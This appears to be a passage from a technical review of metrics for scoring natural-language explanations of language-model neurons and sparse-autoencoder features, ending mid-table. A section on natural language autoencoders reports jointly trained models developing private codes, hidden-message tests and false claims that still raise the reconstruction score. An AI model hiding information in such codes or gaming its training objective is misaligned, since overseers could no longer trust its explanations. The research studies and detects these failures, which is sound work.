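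In best-of-k selection, the explainer writes k explanations and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. Some of the gain in score is luck. If ten explanations are equally good and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.15 above its true value on average. Scoring the winner again on fresh passages removes this inflation, but broad explanations keep their advantage if those passages are again half top and half random.

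Revising an explanation against counterexamples, as OpenAI did, is more promising because it adds evidence that the top passages lack.

OpenAI also tried replacing individual neurons with directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, chosen to be easier to explain. It credits the idea to Leo Gao, who searched for these directions. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, the search begins with a random direction. GPT-4 explains the direction and then simulates its activations from the explanation. The researchers adjust the direction's weights to raise its correlation with the predicted activations, which they hold fixed, and then repeat the process with a new explanation. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The average direction scored higher than about 98.5% of neurons.

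With the predictions held fixed, maximizing the correlation is equivalent to a linear regression that finds the combination of neurons that best matches GPT-4's predictions. If that combination also matches on new text, it is a real discovery, because a weighted sum of the layer's neurons can extract the property. Neurons are often polysemantic, so there is good reason to expect that some directions are easier to explain than single neurons.

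The comparison with 0.147 still exaggerates the difference, because the researchers optimized the directions, but not the neurons, for the score. The search could also overfit. A direction in a layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 adjustable weights, one per neuron, while ten passages of 64 tokens provide only 640 activations to match. Some direction could therefore fit almost any set of predictions on those passages, including predictions from a meaningless explanation. Researchers can tell whether the match is real only by testing it on passages that played no part in the search.

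### Training the writer and the reader together

In simulation, the scorer is a fixed model that has not learned anything from the explainer. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) drop this safeguard. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced them at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA explains a model's whole internal state at one token instead of a single feature. One language model, the verbalizer, receives the state h and writes a text about it. Another, the reconstructor, receives only the text and produces an estimate ĥ. Training rewards both for making the estimate accurate, and the score is the fraction of variance explained:

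FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average state. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing that average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The researchers prevented this by first training both models on summaries written by Claude and by penalizing the verbalizer for moving too far from that starting point. FVE then rose from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8, and the text stayed legible.

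The explanations were also tested for hidden messages. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French reduced FVE only slightly, which is good evidence that the information is not in the exact wording. But the explanations often contained false claims about the text the model had read, and the rate of such claims stayed roughly flat during training. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

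A code can also consist of ordinary sentences that are false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) shows this with small models and texts generated from templates with known facts in each slot. The test changes one claim in an explanation. If the reconstruction gets noticeably worse, the claim is "grounded", meaning that the reconstructor relies on it. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor relied on false claims. For instance, the verbalizer might consistently write "lamp" for a text about a mirror, and the reconstructor would learn that "lamp" stands for a mirror.

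Dingeto confirmed that these were private codes by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never trained with the verbalizer. The share of grounded claims in the affected slots fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained grounded, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse. Paraphrasing would probably miss such a code, because a good paraphrase of a sentence about a lamp still mentions a lamp.

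The codes appeared only in the synthetic setting, but a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had a different problem. Its explanations reconstructed well, at 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of their 1,517 specific claims were grounded. The 2% is a lower bound, because when a topic was known to be present, the test recovered it only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the explanations left the reconstruction intact, but masking their content words destroyed it. The score seems to come from the general subject of the text, with most of the details contributing little. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly argues that a text may be enough to identify an activation without explaining it.

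Optimization also produced real improvements. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) separates them from the defects by having an independent language model answer questions about the source text from the explanation alone. The model then tries again with the explanation of a closely related text that has a different answer. For example, if the source text is "Alice lent Bob a book", the related text might be "Bob lent Alice a book". An explanation that mentions only a loan would not help the model decide who lent the book.

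The advantage of the right explanation over the wrong one roughly doubled early in training, so the explanations became more informative to a reader outside the training process. But unsupported claims and writing defects also increased, and across three models an index of these two problems correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96. In the four released NLAs that the researchers tested, the source contradicted or did not support more than three quarters of the claims. The increase in unsupported claims differs from the flat rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found, perhaps because the models and judges differed.

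Lek and colleagues also found that the objective can fail to reward true information. Suppose a state is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four. The reconstructor's best single guess is therefore no more accurate than before, and the objective doesn't reward the verbalizer for including the word. In their alternative, the reconstructor recovers the state from a noisy copy as well as the text. If the noisy copy leaves only up and right as possibilities, "horizontal" shows that the state is right. This version kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

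The real gains may also come early in training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B. Every measure they tracked improved sharply in the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the explanations became worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model was solving math problems, even though the reconstruction score kept improving. Other abilities, such as revealing a secret word the model had learned to conceal, improved for most of the training. One possible reason for the declines is that the explanations have limited space, so details that help reconstruction displace those that would help a person.

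Bazzani and Mossing then added a reward for claims that a language model could verify against the source text and a penalty for false ones. When they applied both throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged, which is an easy way to avoid false claims. When they applied both only for a further 50 steps at the end, the claims became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most of the other measures.

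## What do the other metrics measure, and what does it mean when they disagree?

Simulation requires a predicted value for every token, but Paulo and colleagues argue that SAE features rarely need this much detail. A feature is zero on nearly all text, so a predictor could account for most of the variance just by identifying when the feature fires and guessing its average active value each time. They therefore treat an explanation as a classifier that separates activating passages from inactive ones, and propose four scores based on this idea that need less compute than simulation. Each score misses different mistakes, so a disagreement between them can show what is wrong with an explanation.

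### Four cheaper scores

In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and five shuffled passages, then marks each passage 1 if it expects the feature to activate and 0 if not. Paulo and colleagues use 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation distribution, and 100 random inactive ones. The score is the accuracy of the answers, which equals balanced accuracy when the two groups are the same size. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, judging 100 passages for each of 100,000 features costs $588. Simulation on the same number of passages costs $3,600 if the researchers can read the scorer's token probabilities, as OpenAI did, and $18,700 if the scorer has to write out a value for every token. Because the scorer doesn't have to find the active token, an explanation can score well even if it describes the wrong words in the right passages.

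Fuzzing tests whether an explanation identifies the tokens on which a feature activates. In EleutherAI's first version, every passage activates the feature and has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. For each feature, 50 passages have the active tokens marked and 20 have randomly chosen inactive ones marked. The score is again balanced accuracy, and scoring costs $676 per 100,000 features. Because every passage has the right context, fuzzing can't expose an explanation that leaves the context out. If a feature activates on "stop" only in "don't stop", the explanation "the word 'stop'" still leads the scorer to the right answer. The marks may also contain cues that help a scorer that ignores the explanation, a problem that Chen examines.

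Surprisal scoring doesn't require the scorer to answer a question. A base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, computes the probability of a passage twice. The first time, the prompt contains the explanation z. The second time, it contains a placeholder z₀, "Various unrelated sentences." The information value of the explanation for a passage x is:

V(x) = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

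Suppose the explanation "text related to banking" raises the log probability of a passage about a bank's branches from −60 to −52, but lowers that of a passage about football from −58 to −59. The information values, V, are then 8 and −1. The score is the AUROC, calculated from V instead of the scorer's confidence. A 70-billion-parameter model has to process every passage twice. Because the score reflects the whole passage, an explanation that matches the passage's subject can score well without identifying the active token.

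Embedding scoring is the cheapest, at about $50 per 100,000 features. A model with 400 million parameters turns the explanation, used as a search query, and each passage into vectors that point in similar directions when the texts are related. The cosine similarity between the explanation and each passage replaces the scorer's answer, and the score is again an AUROC. A model with 7 billion parameters did not give significantly higher scores. Embedding similarity depends largely on subject matter, so it underrates correct explanations of words that can appear in text on any subject.

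### How far the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues computed all four scores and the simulation score for 800 explanations of features in Google's Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

| | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Fuzzing | | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

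The scores can be ordered by what they measure, from the single token to the general subject. Adjacent scores correlate at 0.71 to 0.79, and the correlation falls as scores get further apart in this order, down to 0.15 between simulation and surprisal.

Two features show why the metrics can disagree. One fires on verbs such as "is" in "this is technically correct syntax". Its explanation, which describes verbs that link a subject to further information, scores 0.90 for fuzzing but 0.43 for detection, slightly worse than chance. The scorer recognizes the marked verbs in fuzzing, but detection is harder because similar verbs also appear in passages that don't activate the feature. The other feature's explanation, about URLs with query parameters, scores 0.97 for fuzzing but 0.19 for simulation. The scorer can easily tell a marked link from other marked text, but simulation also requires it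 to identify which tokens within the link activate the feature.

The subject-based scores fail differently. For a feature that fires on "plus" and similar connecting words, the simulation score is 0.73 but the embedding score is only 0.43, because the passages range from potato bread to comic books. For a feature with an explanation about movement and progression, the simulation score is 0.04 and the embedding score is 0.74. Most of the activating passages mention motion, but the scorer selects "waited" when the active words are in "to close down".

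People's ratings agreed best with fuzzing. Raters judged 81 explanations against 700 passages on a four-point scale. Their average ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation, 0.59 with detection, and just over 0.3 with the other two. The scale defined its top rating as an explanation that describes "the activation of the tokens", and this wording may have favored a token-level score.

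The correlation between fuzzing and detection scores varies across experiments. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.71 between the F1 versions of the two scores on 56 features, close to the 0.73 above. But EleutherAI found no correlation for GPT-2 explanations written from random samples of activating passages. In that experiment, the scorer mostly failed to reject wrongly marked passages, so the low fuzzing scores may reflect the scorer's limitations more than the quality of the explanations.

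The study of 56 features also tested intruder detection, in which a person tries to find the passage that does not belong with the others without reading an explanation. People's accuracy correlated with fuzzing scores at 0.69 and with detection scores at 0.50. An explanation's score therefore seems to depend partly on how coherent the feature itself is.

### Generated text, natural text and the model's output

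Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four measures that draw on three kinds of evidence. Clarity compares the description with generated text. GPT-4o mini writes sentences that fit the description, and the researchers run them through the model that contains the feature. If P is the probability that a generated sentence activates the feature more than an ordinary sentence does, the formula is:

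clarity = |2P − 1|

The absolute value allows for neurons that represent a concept with low activations. As published, the formula counts ties as zero. A description whose sentences never activate a rare feature would then have a clarity near 1, because almost every comparison would be a tie between two zero activations. Presumably ties are meant to count as half, as they do in AUC. The clarity of a rare feature's description is then roughly the share of generated sentences that activate the feature.

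Responsiveness and purity use natural text. For each feature, GPT-4o mini judges whether each of 500 sentences expresses the concept clearly, partly or not at all. Fifty of the sentences come from among the strongest activations and 450 from lower ranges. The researchers discard the "partly" group, and responsiveness applies the clarity formula to the other two. Purity is the average precision of the sentences ranked by activation. At each sentence that expresses the concept, one calculates the share of sentences up to and including it that do, then averages these shares. If the first and third sentences of three express the concept, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the purity is 0.83. Purity falls when strong activations occur on text that the description doesn't cover.

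Faithfulness compares the description with the model's output. The researchers change the feature's value while the model continues 50 random texts, and GPT-4o mini judges which continuations express the concept. With R₀ as the share when the feature is set to zero and R as the highest share at any setting, the formula is:

faithfulness = max(R − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

If the share rises from 2% to 30%, the score is 0.28 / 0.98, or about 0.29. To save compute, the researchers run this test only when clarity and responsiveness are both at least 0.5. A description of a feature's output, such as "promotes gendered pronouns", may never be tested because it predicts activations poorly. Paulo and colleagues propose an intervention score that also tests a feature's effect on the output.

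### Why descriptions fail

Many descriptions of SAE features are close to correct but too vague to produce text that activates the feature. Puri and colleagues give the example of a feature for the expression "under someone's belt", described as "belt". It scores low on clarity but high on responsiveness and purity, probably because few ordinary sentences mention belts. This pattern was common enough to form a cluster among the 1,000 SAE features they sampled from Gemma 2 2B. On average, the SAE features scored higher than the model's neurons on responsiveness (0.78 vs. 0.74) and purity (0.69 vs. 0.61), but lower on clarity (0.57 vs. 0.67).

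The problem was worse in larger dictionaries. When the number of features rose from 16,000 to 65,000, average clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, so an explainer has more trouble finding the exact wording.

Low clarity scores are partly due to the explainer. Clarity rose from 0.39 with a very small Llama model as the explainer to 0.61 with GPT-4o. Giving the explainer 20 worked examples instead of none raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61. Showing it 50 activating sentences instead of five helped less, raising clarity from 0.56 to 0.60.

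In other cases, the description is accurate but incomplete because the feature also responds to something else. One feature reacts strongly to "each", as its description says, but also to many unrelated words. Simulation often misses this. In a set of neuron descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B, many with high simulation scores had low purity, and the top 10% by simulation score had lower purity than the full sample. The explainer had been trained on descriptions selected for their simulation scores, so this is a real example of the optimization danger described above.

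A description can also be based on the wrong kind of evidence. Puri and colleagues tried describing each feature by listing the ten tokens it promotes most. These lists had the highest faithfulness of the four methods compared, at 0.29, and the lowest clarity, at 0.38.

### A profile for each mistake

The "stop" example shows how to read the scores together. The feature fires on "stop" after "don't" (60% of the activating passages) or "won't" (40%). Suppose the scorer applies each explanation literally and none of the random inactive passages contains "stop". Of those passages, 98% contain a verb and 10% contain a negative contraction such as "isn't". In fuzzing, one in ten wrongly placed marks falls on a verb and one in 30 falls on a contraction. A fifth of the sentences that a model writes with the word "stop" contain "don't stop" or "won't stop".

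| Explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The word "stop" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Verbs | 0.51 | 0.95 | about 0 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Negative contractions | 0.95 | 0.48 | about 0 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

Only clarity shows that the explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad. The narrow explanation has perfect clarity, because every sentence with "don't stop" activates the feature, but it scores lower on the other metrics. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) group the metrics the same way, likening clarity to precision, and detection, fuzzing, responsiveness and purity to recall.

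The explanation "Verbs" scores high on fuzzing and low on detection, like the real feature for linking verbs. It identifies the right kind of token but gives no useful information about the context. "Negative contractions" scores low on fuzzing and high on detection, because it picks out the right passages but the wrong word.

The purity of "verbs" is misleading because almost every sentence contains a verb, so almost every sentence near the top of the ranking will too, whatever the feature does. Puri and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that concepts are rare, but an explainer can still write a description that fits nearly every sentence.

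Real scorers make mistakes, so a profile suggests a cause without proving it. The next table adds another possible cause for each profile.

| Profile | Likely cause | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| High fuzzing, low detection | Right token, missing or vague context | The context is too long for the passage |
| High detection, low fuzzing | Right context, wrong token | The scorer can't handle the marks |
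| High fuzzing, low simulation | Right phrase, wrong tokens within it | The scorer guesses activation strengths badly |
| High simulation, low embedding | A correct explanation of a word with no fixed subject | The embedding model misses the connection |
| High detection, low clarity | Explanation too broad | The generator writes unusual sentences |
| High clarity, low purity | Explanation too narrow, or a polysemantic feature | The rater misses indirect expressions of the concept |
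| Everything low | Wrong explanation, or no coherent pattern | The feature is easier to describe by its output |

Each alternative suggests a further check. For instance, if a person can use the explanation to tell the correctly marked passages from the others, the scorer is at fault.

### Tracing a bad score to its source

When every score is low, rewriting the explanation helps only if the feature has a pattern to describe. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive system for checking whether it does. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each explain every feature, and each explanation gets fuzzing, detection and embedding scores. An expert examines the feature's nine scores, the points on which the explanations agree, and 20 activating passages.

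The diagnosis has three stages. First, the expert compares pairs of similar features to see whether they divide one concept arbitrarily. For example, one feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", while another fired on "state". Each had an accurate explanation, so scoring them one at a time would not have revealed the problem. Second, the expert decides whether the explanations are adequate. If they aren't, the expert then determines whether the explainer missed a pattern in the wording or context, or whether the passages have no coherent pattern, which is called "noisy activation". Better prompts may fix the explainer's failures, but noisy activation calls for retraining the SAE.

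Three experts each spent about two hours on a dictionary of 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B, labeling 138 to 168 items by hand. A classifier then extended their labels to the rest. It classed 45–51% of the features as well explained, 43–46% as noisy, and only 5–9% as having missed patterns. The exact shares are doubtful, because the classifier's labels often disagreed with a reference set that one of the researchers had labeled with help from an AI model. But noisy activation was also the most common failure among the individual features the experts labeled by hand.

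The study also tested a rule that assigns categories from the scores alone. The rule correctly identified 84% of the well-explained features in the reference set, more than any expert working alone (55–75%). But it identified only 10% of the noisy features as noisy, compared with 67–87% for the experts, and classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained. A decent score is therefore weak evidence that a feature has a coherent pattern.

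Across all five categories, the rule's average F1 was 0.36, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the individual experts and 0.62 for their combined labels. The experts' hand labels alone scored 0.60 to 0.65, so much of the error came from the classifier. The reference set reflects one researcher's judgment, which limits what we can conclude from any of these figures. "Noisy" may also be the wrong label for some features, since Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic features and features best described by their output may need separate categories.

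One of the three experts disregarded the scores, and another reported that they had little influence. The third used them to check decisions but never changed a decision as a result.

### Several scores, shared errors

Several high scores are strong evidence only if the tests could have failed for different reasons. In the "stop" example, the broad explanation gets perfect detection, responsiveness and purity scores because the inactive passages don't contain "stop". More scores computed on the same passages, such as embedding and surprisal scores, would not reveal the mistake, but adding a single passage about a bus stop could.

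Metrics that use the same scorer can also share its errors. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B for simulation, fuzzing and detection, so if it applies a grammatical term incorrectly, all three scores may fall together. When they replaced Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulation scorer on a subset of 100 features, the correlation between simulation and fuzzing scores rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and the correlation between simulation and detection scores rose from 0.31 to 0.38. Some of the disagreement between scores therefore seems to come from scorer errors.

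When one model both writes and scores an explanation, it may interpret its own wording more accurately than another reader would, which could bias the score. Llama does both in DECODE. Kim and colleagues argue that classification reduces this bias because the scorer identifies passages rather than rating the writing. That prevents simple favoritism, but the scorer could still classify passages more accurately if it interprets a vague phrase in a way other readers wouldn't. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids the problem by having two models score each other's explanations, although both directions of the test use the same passages.

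Averaging scores reduces random error, but less so when the errors are correlated. If k scores have errors with the same standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of:

σ × √[(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k]

Averaging three scores with independent errors reduces the typical error by 42%. If the errors are correlated at ρ = 0.7, the reduction is only 11%. The correlations between scores in the earlier table don't estimate ρ, because they also reflect real differences between good and bad explanations. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the scores share.

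### Whether to combine the scores

Average scores are convenient for screening thousands of features. EleutherAI found that the average of detection and fuzzing correlated with simulation at 0.61, and DECODE uses average scores to filter out the worst explanations before an expert looks at the rest. But an average doesn't show how an explanation is wrong. In the "stop" example, the average of the five scores is 0.84 for both the broad and the narrow explanation, and about 0.5 for both "verbs" and "negative contractions".

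Requiring a minimum on every score would catch all four mistakes, but it would also reject many good explanations. If a correct explanation has a 90% chance of passing each of five tests, and the results are independent, it passes all five only 59% of the time. Some requirements would also be unreasonable. The explanation of "plus" would fail for its low embedding score even though it predicts the active tokens well.

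Reporting each metric separately, as Puri and colleagues and Boggust and colleagues do, preserves the most information. Boggust and colleagues compare ordinary descriptions with ones in a structured language, similar to a search pattern. The structured descriptions scored higher on clarity than those from one common method in all three dictionaries tested, but higher on detection, fuzzing and responsiveness in only two. An average would have hidden that difference. However, separate scores don't produce a ranking, and researchers can emphasize whichever one favors their method. The scores also differ in reliability, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* advises against using fuzzing alone.

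Researchers who need a single number can combine a measure of recall with a measure of precision. For "the word 'stop'", the scorer accepts all the activating passages, and 20% of the generated sentences activate the feature. Treating these figures as recall and precision gives an F1 of 0.33. For "'stop' after 'don't'", the figures are 60% and 100%, and F1 is 0.75. Both match the scores from the original set of 1,000 passages.

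They match only because the example assumes that generated sentences contain "don't stop" and "won't stop" as often as natural ones do. A model asked for sentences with "stop" might write mostly "don't stop", which would make the broad explanation look precise. Oikarinen and colleagues also point out that generated examples never cover a whole concept, so tests based on them alone have the opposite bias and favor explanations that are too narrow.

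## Which similar texts and features must an explanation rule out?

As the "stop" example showed, random inactive passages seldom reveal that an explanation is too broad. If a feature fires on "plaintiff" in accounts of American civil cases, the explanation "formal writing about disputes" is too broad, yet it would still separate those accounts from random passages about football or recipes. To test whether an explanation captures more than the topic, researchers need close negatives, which are passages that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature.

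Gao and colleagues warned in 2024 that overly broad explanations can create an "illusion" of interpretability, and that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific. They also found precision extremely expensive to measure with GPT-4 as the scorer. For their own measurements they used Neuron to Graph, which describes a feature with short token patterns and wildcards instead of English sentences. A computer can check these patterns against a lot of text without a language model, but the patterns can't express an idea like "court cases". Random negatives are still common in tests of English explanations, and Kim and colleagues used them in November 2026.

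### Similar sentences from existing text

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, choose negative sentences by similarity instead. Such searches can take little compute. Once researchers have recorded a feature's activations on a corpus, every passage where the feature stayed at zero is a candidate. An embedding model can then rank the candidates by similarity to a reference text.

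A search for similar text can start from an activating passage or from the explanation itself. For the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", a search from the passage "We won't stop until it's finished" might find "We won't quit until it's finished". A search from the explanation "the word 'stop'" would find text about bus stops. Searching from the explanation is better at finding text that the explanation wrongly covers, but it tests each explanation on different text, so the scores of two competing explanations are hard to compare. Negatives chosen for their similarity to the activating passages are the same for both. In 2024, EleutherAI suggested searching with embeddings of the explanation but left it for future work.

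Ma and colleagues report that their close negatives falsify explanations more effectively and reveal biases in existing methods. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, says they identified a bias toward recall. This bias makes an explainer that writes broad explanations look better than it is, as also happens with top-and-random sampling.

Existing explanations tend to ignore polysemanticity, so Ma and colleagues also use a structured format with separate components. For the GPT-2 neuron that activates on days of the week and on company names when they follow "on", one component could describe the days and another the companies. A tester could then check each component separately.

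Close negatives matter more when an explanation has several components, because adding a component can only increase the number of passages the explanation covers. Suppose that 100 passages activate this neuron, 60 with a day and 40 with a company. The component "days of the week after 'on'" is exactly right, but alone it has a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.75. Adding "company names" raises recall to 1. But if that component also fits 160 inactive passages in which the company doesn't follow "on", F1 falls to 0.56. With random negatives that mention no companies, F1 would rise to 1, and the faulty component would look like an improvement.

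Ma and colleagues revise explanations with a tree search. In a single chain of revisions, if the explainer narrows "company names" to "Google", the next revision has to start from a component that is too narrow. A tree can keep several revisions of the same explanation, so the search can return to "company names" and try "company names after 'on'". They report that both the component format and the tree search improve the explanations. The successor study, *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), adds counterexamples that a language model constructs.

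### Texts that activate a neighboring feature

An SAE's dictionary is another source of close negatives. Each feature has a decoder direction, its fixed direction d in the SAE's sum. Features with similar decoder directions change the model's internal state in similar ways and often respond to related text. Large dictionaries contain many such neighbors because they divide concepts more finely.

In July 2024, EleutherAI tested whether explanations of GPT-2 features could distinguish each feature from similar ones. For each feature, the researchers found the ten neighbors with the highest cosine similarity between decoder directions and used the neighbors' top ten activating passages as negatives. Detection's balanced accuracy dropped from over 80% to about chance, then rose again when they used more distant neighbors. The explanations described groups of similar features well enough but didn't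 distinguish the features within them.

The researchers acknowledged that similar features often fire on the same text and that their test did not exclude passages where both were active. Some of the "negatives" therefore activated the feature being explained, and a scorer that correctly accepted them lost points.

This flaw probably can't account for the whole drop. Suppose the scorer is right about 80% of activating passages and 80% of inactive ones, and let q be the share of the neighbors' passages that also activate the feature. The scorer accepts 80% of those passages, and each acceptance counts as an error. The measured balanced accuracy is:

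[0.8 + 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q] / 2 = 0.8 − 0.3q

Balanced accuracy falls to 0.65 if half of the neighbors' passages activate the feature, and to 0.5 only if all of them do. Unless nearly all of them activated it, the scorer must also have done worse on passages that did not.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* removes the flaw by limiting the inactive examples to those on which a feature with a similar decoder direction fires. The table gives the average AUROC for 100 randomly chosen features from each model's standard SAE.

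| Model | Qwen explains: random, harder | Mistral explains: random, harder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753, 0.677 | 0.714, 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723, 0.641 | 0.704, 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773, 0.668 | 0.734, 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812, 0.700 | 0.791, 0.713 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789, 0.670 | 0.764, 0.673 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819, 0.675 | 0.783, 0.691 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832, 0.708 | 0.786, 0.705 |
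| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833, 0.675 | 0.777, 0.675 |

All 16 scores fall, by between 0.04 and 0.16. The average drops from 0.79 to 0.68 for Qwen's explanations and from 0.76 to 0.68 for Mistral's. Since chance is 0.5, the explanations lose about a third of their advantage over guessing, but they still partly distinguish a feature from its neighbors.

This is a much milder result than EleutherAI's. Removing the passages that activate both features probably helped, and using smaller dictionaries may have too. These dictionaries have between 3,072 and 16,384 features, while the GPT-2 dictionaries that EleutherAI explained had about 132,000, so nearest neighbors in EleutherAI's dictionaries were probably more alike. EleutherAI also used the passages that activated the neighbors most strongly.

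Harder negatives can lower scores and also change comparisons between them. When Qwen writes the explanations, features from Gemma-2-9B score 0.08 higher than features from GPT-2 on random negatives, but the two score equally on the harder set.

The modified SAE tested in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also looks less effective on the harder negatives. It is trained after removing the one direction along which the model's internal states vary most. In the five models where the study reports clear gains for the 100 most important features, the modification raises their average score on random negatives by 0.20 when Qwen writes the explanations and by 0.08 when Mistral does. On the harder negatives, the gains are 0.14 and 0.02. Much of the improvement therefore seems to be in identifying the general topic.

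*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* uses a baseline that finds the most similar feature in the training set and copies its description. The paper uses this baseline to check whether a trained explainer does more than memorize and interpolate, but it could also be used to check an explanation's score. If a feature's own explanation scores no higher than the copied one, the score gives no evidence that the explainer found anything specific to that feature.

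### Many features with one label

McCann asks whether a reader could work out from an explanation which feature it describes. The reader can't if several features have the same explanation, even if it is true of each of them. McCann calls this a descriptive collision, the reverse of polysemanticity.

The evidence comes from 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers labeled by hand for an earlier project, *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They used only 235 different labels, and 593 of the features (82.1%) share a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covers 101 features, and "plural animate nouns" covers another 36.

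McCann measures the remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Identifying one of 722 features takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits. If nₐ features share the label a, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ nₐ bits. The average over all N features is:

remaining uncertainty = Σ (nₐ / N) × log₂ nₐ

This comes to 2.85 bits, the same uncertainty as choosing among about seven equally likely features. The label therefore supplies the other 6.65 bits, or 70% of the total. For a feature labeled "plural nouns", the remaining uncertainty is log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits.

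The 82.1% evidently comes from a narrow group of related features, so it is not an estimate for features in general. Of the 15 most common labels, 13 concern singular and plural words and the other two are "he" and "she". A random sample of features from a dictionary would cover more topics and probably have fewer collisions.

The count also depends on exact wording. "Plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different labels, which hides some collisions. On the other hand, the count excludes the notes that annotators added to some features. Features labeled "plural nouns" have notes such as "algebra contexts" and "multiple languages", so the annotators had seen differences that the labels left out.

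McCann expects collisions to be at least as common among machine-written explanations, because automated explainers see fewer activations than the annotators did, but he did not test this. Exact repeats could well be rarer, since the human labels average three words and a typical explainer writes a full sentence. Two differently worded sentences can still describe the same set of texts, and finding those collisions requires comparing what the sentences mean.

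Many of the label collisions won't mislead a reader who knows each feature's model and layer, because features in different layers or models are different objects even if they respond to the same words. A model may also represent plural nouns in several layers because later computations use that information. Of the 106 labels that appear more than once, 60 occur in at least two layers.

A feature's location, meaning its combination of layer and component, doesn't always distinguish it from others with the same label. By McCann's count, the 101 "plural nouns" features occupy 18 locations, an average of between five and six per location. All ten features labeled "she" are in one location, as are all nine labeled "he". To tell such features apart, a reader needs either a more exact label or the feature's number.

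### The discrimination score

Detection can't reveal a collision because it tests one feature at a time. McCann proves that if two features have the same explanation and fire on the same test passages, they get the same detection score. This proof shows little, since no test on those passages could separate them. More usefully, he points out that "plural nouns" could score 0.95 for one feature and almost as much for many others.

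He proposes a discrimination score that compares a feature f with k similar features. Similarity here is the Jaccard index, which is the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one. For each neighbor g, the tester draws pairs of texts. The text t⁺ activates f but not g, and t⁻ activates g but not f. A judge model J reads f's explanation E and gives the probability that f fires on each text. The score is:

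S = (1/k) × Σ P[J(t⁺, E) > J(t⁻, E)]

The sum runs over the k neighbors, and P is the share of pairs in which the judge gives t⁺ the higher probability. An explanation that fits both features equally well should score about 0.5, but only if ties count as half. The published formula counts them as zero.

Suppose f fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and a neighbor g fires on "stop" after "won't" or "can't". A corpus has 12 passages with "don't stop", eight with "won't stop" and ten with "can't stop". Eight of the 30 passages activate both features, so their Jaccard index is 8/30, or about 0.27. The test can't include these eight passages, so every t⁺ contains "don't stop" and every t⁻ contains "can't stop".

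The next table assumes that the judge applies each explanation literally. The middle three columns give the balanced accuracy of detection with different negatives. The random text doesn't contain "stop".

| Explanation of f | Random text | Bus stops | "Can't stop" | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
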